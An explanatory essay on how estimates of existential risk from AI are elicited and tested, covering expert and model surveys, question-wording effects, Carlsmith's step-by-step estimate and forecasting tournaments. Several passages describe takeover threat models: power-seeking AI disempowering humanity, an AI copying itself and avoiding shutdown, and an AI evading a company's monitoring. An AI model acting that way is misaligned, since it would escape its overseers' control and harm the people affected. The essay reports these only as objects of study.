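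Self-selection alone can produce a large gap between groups' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, respondents gave extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power an average probability of 50.5%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in a 2023 survey, the average was 16.2% and the median 5%. People who choose to attend an event about human extinction are probably more worried than most to begin with.

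### What 241 language models agree on

AI models' answers cluster even more tightly, though the models have no colleagues to impress. In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the results.

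| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models can't all have copied Hubinger, because about half of them came out before March 2026, six months before his post. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training text, including published surveys of experts, as well as choices developers made during alignment. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the explanations. Newer models gave more similar answers than older ones did, perhaps because they share more of their training data.

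Someone who mistook the answers for 241 independent measurements would be far too confident. The standard error, which estimates how far an average is likely to be off by chance, would be 4.6 / √241, or only 0.3 percentage points. But this formula assumes that the models make separate mistakes. If every pair of models has errors with a correlation of *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then *n* models are worth only

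$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models would be worth about ten. With 0.5, they would be worth two. We don't know the real correlation, and the narrow spread doesn't reveal it. If the text that the models learned from puts the risk too high or too low, they could all be wrong together and still agree.

Cantrill suspects that Coxon caught his fear from others, and warns that "the sheer number of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence". Researchers who adopt a colleague's fear add no more evidence than Ben did when he adopted Ana's 25%. The same is true of researchers who dismiss the danger because their colleagues do.

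The models may be doing more than repeating an average. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% among the cheapest to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk considers whether advanced models might be starting to understand what they can do, but says that his results don't show this. He suggests training models without any published estimates and seeing whether they still give similar answers. Nobody can do the same with AI researchers, but an interviewer can ask them whose estimates they had seen before settling on their own.

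## How much does the answer depend on how the question is put?

The interviewer's wording may also influence the answer. If researchers say 5% to one question and 10% to another about almost the same event, anyone who quotes either number is partly reporting the effect of the question's wording. Surveys can measure this effect by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. The groups should hold similar views, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the wording.

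### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025), the survey that supplied Kauk's question, did this. In October 2023, Katja Grace's team questioned 2,778 people who had recently published in at least one of six leading AI venues.

Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on", then named a cause, and then continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the differences between them:

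| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, on the assumption that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

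That is odd, because an "extremely bad" outcome seems to cover at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and assuming that the machines exist should make it more likely. Yet the same people's answers averaged 14% to 19% when they were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

Answers changed less when a question was repeated in the same words. Grace and colleagues had asked smaller groups the first two questions in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The medians were the same, at 5% and 10%, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. On the five-outcome question, the mean for the worst outcome changed more, falling from 14% to 9%.

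Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers thought the framing of the questions, and funding from groups worried about AI, had biased the results toward alarm. Grace answers several such complaints in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which ran the survey. Only 15% of those invited took part, but the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

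This makes it unlikely that people already very worried about AI produced the 5% median by volunteering in large numbers. It doesn't address the complaint about framing, because people who had never thought about the subject saw the same questions as everyone else and may have been the easiest to influence.

Grace also accepts that we can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry about those more than extinction. A headline like "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates the survey's result.

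These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as his comparison in November 2026. That month, Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). In 2023, 35% chose a slower pace, but that question asked which rate of progress would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". Opinion may well have shifted, but we can't tell by how much because the two questions were so different.

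### Why a narrower event got a higher number

Every catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the question about control should get the same probability as the broader question or a lower one. Yet its median answer was twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both questions, but with random groups of this size, the median for the control question should still have been no higher than the median for the broader one.

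The medians exaggerate the gap because most people answer in round numbers, which tends to make a median jump from 5% to 10%. The median was 5% when 47% of the group gave 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did.

The means are a better guide. They differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap in 2022 was in the same direction. The wording probably does affect the answers, but by far less than a doubling.

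One likely explanation is that the narrower question suggests how the catastrophe could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found something similar in 1983. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the second group's average estimate was higher, at 3.1% compared with 2.2%. The earthquake gave people a way to imagine the flood, and "inability to control" may do the same for an AI catastrophe.

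Some respondents may also have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given and estimated only how likely it is to kill us. Their answer would then be a conditional probability, which could reasonably be higher than an unconditional one. Grace and colleagues could have tested this by asking some respondents first whether humans will lose control, and then what would happen if they did.

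The 100-year limit lowered the mean surprisingly little, from 16.2% to 14.4%. A time limit should lower the probability, but this difference is small enough to be chance. Perhaps researchers expect nearly all of the danger to come within 100 years, or perhaps they have a general number in mind for "AI catastrophe" and pay little attention to the period.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Predictions of when powerful AI will arrive depend much more on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

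This affects p(doom) because many people base theirs partly on when they expect such AI to arrive. Suppose a researcher thinks that high-level machine intelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If she answers like the first group, she gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and her probability of catastrophe from AI that has arrived by then is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. If she answers like the second group, she doesn't reach 50% until 2057, so her estimate for 2040 must be below 10%, even though she considers the AI just as dangerous.

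An even larger gap appeared between two descriptions of nearly the same achievement. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every human *task* better and more cheaply than people. A separate group, asked about every human *occupation*, gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap. Before answering, the second group had also considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about a hard case may have made them more cautious.

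Asking for a year doesn't always produce earlier dates. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI will be able to feel and perceive. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the formats. The comparison is weakened because people who had to supply years couldn't answer "never", but it suggests that we can't apply a standard correction to every forecast.

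Sometimes a survey asks for something other than a probability without its readers noticing. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected that the institute had presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. According to an update in *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then changed its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the "rapid" scenario.

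The two quantities can be very different. Someone may be confident that a small party will get 23% of the vote but think it has almost no chance of winning. Similarly, every panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" while giving that scenario a probability of 5% or 60%.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

The most extreme result comes from a survey of the general public, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That answer looks ordinary, since it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

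In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities. These included tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction by AI was now 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than 2%. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

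The second set of answers puts the chance that AI kills everyone this century at a third of the chance that a newborn becomes president. A government could reasonably ignore a risk that small, but it would have to treat a 2% risk as an emergency.

The institute introduced the new format and the examples at the same time, so it is unclear how much each mattered. The format may have mattered because people usually see percentages between 1 and 99, whereas "1 in X" makes them think of lotteries and encourages them to choose a large number. The examples may have mattered because most of us have little idea how unlikely rare events are. Someone who learns that the chance of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000 may decide that extinction must be even less likely.

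Four groups would be enough to separate these explanations. Two would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see examples. A fifth group could see examples of common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). If those examples brought the answers back up to a few percent, that would suggest people mostly place the probability of extinction within the range they have just seen.

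As of October 2025, AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect, so it appears nobody had separated the two causes. The institute also didn't try the second method on the experts or superforecasters in its tournament. Those groups may be less easily swayed, since many of their members already had opinions about AI and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would divide an answer by 600, turning the experts' 3% into 0.005%.

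Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who say 5% mean something tiny. A person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave much higher answers, such as 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates to one in millions, people who had studied risks for years should already give estimates that low.

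The first two reasons are good evidence against a simple rounding error. The third is weaker, since worry may have led those people to study the subject. Another possibility is that the graduates had no settled probability at all. In that case, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million was their real belief, and each method helped create the answer it recorded. Researchers with firm opinions about how a catastrophe would happen should be less affected by how the question is put, but only a test on researchers could confirm this.

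### The Harvard audience

The survey of a Harvard audience in March 2026 is at the opposite extreme, with an average of 50.5%. The audience had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated the event, took their question from the 2023 survey of AI authors with two changes, as they explain in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

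First, they told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The original question left respondents to judge how likely governments were to step in. This condition could have a large effect, since Christiano thought a similar one might more than double his estimate of the probability of an AI takeover.

Second, people chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest, "under 5%", covered both 4% and one in 30 million. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip". Someone with no clear opinion may treat the middle option as the moderate choice, even though it is about ten times the median in the 2023 survey. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so everyone who chose 40–60% counted as 50%.

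The audience was also self-selected. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. This survey differs from the one in 2023 in self-selection, the added condition, the seven ranges and more than two years of AI progress, and we can't tell how much of the 34-point gap each explains. Kestin and Soares could have learned the effect of the condition by leaving it out of the question for a random half of the audience.

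Their before-and-after comparison is more informative because the question stayed the same. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up one range, to 60–80%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their answer and none lowered it, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. The six-point rise in the average after about an hour of argument and discussion was much smaller than the gap between the two surveys.

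### Splitting a catastrophe into causes

Interviewers can also change the answer by dividing the event into parts. In 1994, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed *support theory* to explain why. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. If *s*(*A*) is the support a person finds for *A*, and *s*(*B*) is the support for the alternative, the person's probability for *A* is

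$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

When an interviewer splits *A* into two separate causes, *A*₁ and *A*₂, the support for the parts usually adds up to more than the support for the whole:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Suppose a man finds 1 unit of support for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 19 for "it doesn't", so he puts the probability of catastrophe at 1/20, or 5%. When he is then asked separately about loss of control and about terrorists using AI, he remembers arguments that didn't come to mind the first time, and finds 1.2 units of support for the first and 0.8 for the second. His support for catastrophe now totals 2 units, which raises the probability to 2/21, or about 9.5%, although he has learned nothing new.

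Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its answers added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the question made the estimate more accurate. But splitting also raised the total for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%.

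The theory also predicts that splitting the *alternative* will lower the answer. If the man hears four ways the future could go without a catastrophe, he may find 30 units of support for them instead of 19, and his probability of catastrophe would fall to 1/31, or about 3%. This could explain why AI authors gave "extremely bad" a mean of only 9% when it was one of five outcomes, since the other four outcomes gave them more ways to imagine things turning out acceptably.

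A survey that asks separately about rogue AI, engineered viruses, automated war and dictatorship may produce a higher total probability than one that asks about "AI catastrophe", even if no event is counted twice. Double counting, which affects the 24 risks in the Delphi study, would raise the total further.

### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Splitting a catastrophe into steps that must *all* happen usually has the opposite effect. If there are six steps, and each has probability *p* once the earlier ones have happened, the total is *p*⁶:

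| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

Someone who considers every step more likely than not can therefore reach an overall probability of only 5%. Raising the estimate for each of six steps from 80% to 90% doubles the result, though the difference may feel small for any one step.

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

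| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and acts on them with an understanding of its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe versions than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
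| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, permanently | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Small changes to each probability also add up quickly. Raising every one of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points (and the last to 100%) increases his overall estimate from 5% to almost 13%, while lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.6%. Carlsmith published the 5% estimate in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

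Yudkowsky calls the main objection to such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". His standard example comes from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, so his win doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but Yudkowsky thought the method had at least three faults.

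- People don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived the first hurdle is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the next should go up. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first hurdle and 80% at each of the other five, his total would have been 16%.
- People hesitate to give any step 98% or 99%, even when it deserves it. Six steps at 98% give 89%, but cautiously writing 85% for each brings the total down to 38%.
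- The event may happen by a route that skips a step. An AI might take control without first doing $1 trillion of noticeable damage, for example, and Carlsmith's product leaves that future out.

Soares, the speaker at Harvard, gave a total above 77% in his review of Carlsmith's report. He has argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival required six steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of survival would be 26% and the chance of disaster 74%. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the result depends on which outcome a person divides into steps, and neither choice is neutral.

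There are still good reasons to use steps. Without them, people can forget how many things have to happen and judge a vivid story too likely, as they did with the Californian earthquake. Steps also show where people disagree. Ben Garfinkel, who gave 0.4% in another review of Carlsmith's report, could compare his answers with Soares's one step at a time. A researcher can check for bias by estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, then through the steps that lead to it, and then through the steps that lead to survival. If the three estimates are 10%, 5% and 60%, their average isn't very useful until the researcher has worked out why they differ.

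### When the reader has to do the adding

In support theory, people supply a probability for each part, and a researcher adds them up. Readers of a risk report instead get the probabilities from someone else and must combine them themselves.

Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found in 2023 that listing a danger's causes can make it seem *less* likely, which they named the "unlikelihood effect". In one experiment, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who read that seven kinds of flea each accounted for about 8 percentage points of that chance judged infection less likely than those who read that a single kind accounted for all of it. Karmarkar and Kupor found the effect in 13 experiments, and thought that reading several low numbers makes people think of unlikely things.

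Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found another explanation for much of the effect. When they re-analyzed the original data, most people who saw the list had answered close to 58%, but a small group had given extremely low answers that pulled the average down. They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven numbers, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them to get 58%. The effect disappeared among people whose explanations mentioned the 58%.

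Ingendahl and colleagues still consider the effect real, but they trace at least part of it to a few people who missed or misunderstood the total. In further experiments, simple aids such as a diagram or a memory check reduced the effect and sometimes eliminated it. A researcher who gives 4% for loss of control, 3% for engineered viruses and 3% for war, with no overlap between them, should therefore also state the 10% total. Otherwise, some readers may think the overall risk is about 3%.

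## Can the estimates be checked against events?

Finding out whether a researcher's 10% risk estimate was good is much harder than correcting a reader who mistakes it for 3%. Harford explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, checks forecasts by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

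### How much a quiet decade can show

Checking someone's calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and even fifty can be too few. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of fifty unrelated events that really have a 5% chance. About one time in ten, five or more of them will happen, and her forecasts will look accurate or too low. With 500 such events, the chance that fifty or more happen is negligible, so her overestimation would be clear.

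Extinction forecasts can be checked against only one outcome. Asking more researchers doesn't help, because fifty who each say 10% are forecasting the same event and will all look right or wrong together.

Survival is still some evidence. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% a decade and another puts it at 0.1%, and both think that it is the same every year. Humanity gets through five years with probability 0.9^0.5, or 94.9%, on the first view and 0.999^0.5, or 99.95%, on the second. Five quiet years therefore favor the second view by a factor of

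$$\frac{0.999^{0.5}}{0.9^{0.5}} \approx 1.05$$

Someone who started out thinking the two views were equally plausible should now give the second a probability of 51.3%. Her estimate of the risk per decade falls from 5.05% to 4.92%. Humanity would have to survive for about 105 years to provide evidence as strong as Ana's experiment, which tripled her odds.

Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against forecasts of extinction soon than against forecasts of extinction later. If someone gives extinction a 90% chance within five years and humanity survives that period, the evidence favors a 0.1% estimate over the 90% one by about ten to one. Such years are almost no evidence against someone who thinks the danger begins only when somebody builds superintelligence, because that person also expected no catastrophe before then. Hubinger's ">10%" lies between these cases. If humanity is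 alive in September 2036, that won't show he was wrong, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks survival is nine times as likely.

### The 2022 tournament

Researchers can test the same people on questions that can be answered sooner, instead of waiting for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly for this purpose. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which is more than the total she gives, so the two totals may have been swapped.

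The tournament had four stages, in which people made forecasts, explained their reasons, and revised both after working in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. For years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, because it couldn't wait for the answers. It counted a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for AI:

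| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they may not have been typical. One reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

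The institute plans to compare the forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve around 2024, 2030 and 2050. Humanity's survival until 2030 won't settle the argument about extinction, because both groups' median extinction forecasts for that year are so low that survival will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Some of them were about AI tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. Another question asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*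 reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate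 on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but this still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

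The institute then divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero.

### Whom the results favor

The experts' better results on AI are only weak evidence that we should trust them about extinction, because the four results aren't independent. All of them depended on how fast language models would improve after 2022, so a forecaster who misjudged that would probably miss all four.

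Forecasters have kept making the same error since then, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of his examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year.

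This is a good reason to distrust superforecasters about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to distrust them about what happens afterwards. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI can cheaply replace human labor or has transformed the world just as deeply. According to Hadshar, the median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than when powerful AI arrives, and nobody has yet tested either group on that.

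The institute could easily have missed a modest relationship between forecasting skill and long-run views, because the participants were similar in ability and 38 questions measure ability only roughly. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to predicting extinction. But neither side can yet use this test to claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

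Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run, but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. But someone who sincerely believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it is much more capable would also give ordinary short-run forecasts. Both explanations fit the data, and forecasters of either kind would score about the same on questions that resolve by 2025.

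### Events that could change people's minds

The best questions for checking the estimates would be ones on which worried and unworried people expect different things soon. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in April and May 2023, in a study where people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It calls this an adversarial collaboration. The study used a strict definition of catastrophe that excluded a permanent dictatorship. Its 22 participants were 11 skeptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts, and 11 concerned experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by effective altruists.

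The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over the project, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't what had changed their estimates. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

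Each side also named *cruxes*, questions that would usually be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change its estimate. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would conclude that an AI can independently copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If there is no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, since years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the skeptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, but that it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

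That would be a tenfold increase, yet the skeptics didn't expect to learn much from the question. If their numbers are coherent, the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their present one. Writing *x* for their estimate if no such finding appears,

$$0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99 \times x = 0.1\%, \qquad x \approx 0.09\%$$

They were therefore 99% sure that the answer would move them only from 0.1% to 0.09%.

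A war of at least a year between major powers was another crux for the concerned group. Karger thought this might be because such a war would make governments rush to develop AI, as they did with nuclear weapons in the Second World War. Otherwise, the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's main cruxes were about progress in alignment, while the skeptics wanted to see deadly new technologies or an AI trying to seize power. Many popular topics, including AI's near-term effect on the economy, turned out to be poor cruxes. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a good crux for both groups, but this is indirect evidence at best and could lead to the double counting that affected Ana and Ben.

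One of the best cruxes would close the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. The institute notes that this isn't entirely surprising, because if both sides expected a question to settle the matter, they would already disagree less. Its researchers have kept looking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions.

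Much of the disagreement was about dates too distant to check. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically valuable kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Such outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, many of the skeptics evidently weren't confident that AI would be safe, and they expected any disaster to take much longer.

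Most of the study's questions will resolve in 2030. One side may prove to have predicted the AI of 2030 much better than the other. The institute leaves open how much we should then trust that side's predictions about 2100.

### Scoring smaller harms first

AI may also cause smaller disasters, and forecasts of those can be checked. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast was $25 billion for 2026 and $46 billion for 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and $31 billion and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts can be compared with the FBI's totals, but only for the scenario that happens. If progress falls between the two, neither set strictly applies.

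Even when a question is clear, someone may have to judge whether an event counts. The median panelist gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

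In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute started to collect forecasts from AI models as well. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models, initially GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The system runs every week.

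AIRO covers periods from six months to the end of the century, and harms of many sizes. One threshold, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. At the top of the scale is a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The models' first forecasts of one caused by AI, made on September 10, were higher than those of the institute's human experts:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | AIRO | Expert panel |
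|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Harford reported a 2050 figure of less than 5%, perhaps from a later week, so anyone who quotes the dashboard should give the date. The models also forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later. When each model assumed a result at the high end of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42.

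A system that makes so many forecasts will soon have a long record, but weekly forecasts of the same event don't each add a new test. If no AI disaster kills 100,000 people in 2027, that is one outcome, even if the models estimated the probability of such a disaster fifty times.

The larger difficulty is that this approach assumes skill at forecasting small harms carries over to large ones. Harford thinks smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". This is plausible because an AI that gets past a company's monitoring to steal money may exploit the same weakness as one trying to take control. A forecaster who understands how often monitoring fails would have an advantage in predicting both.

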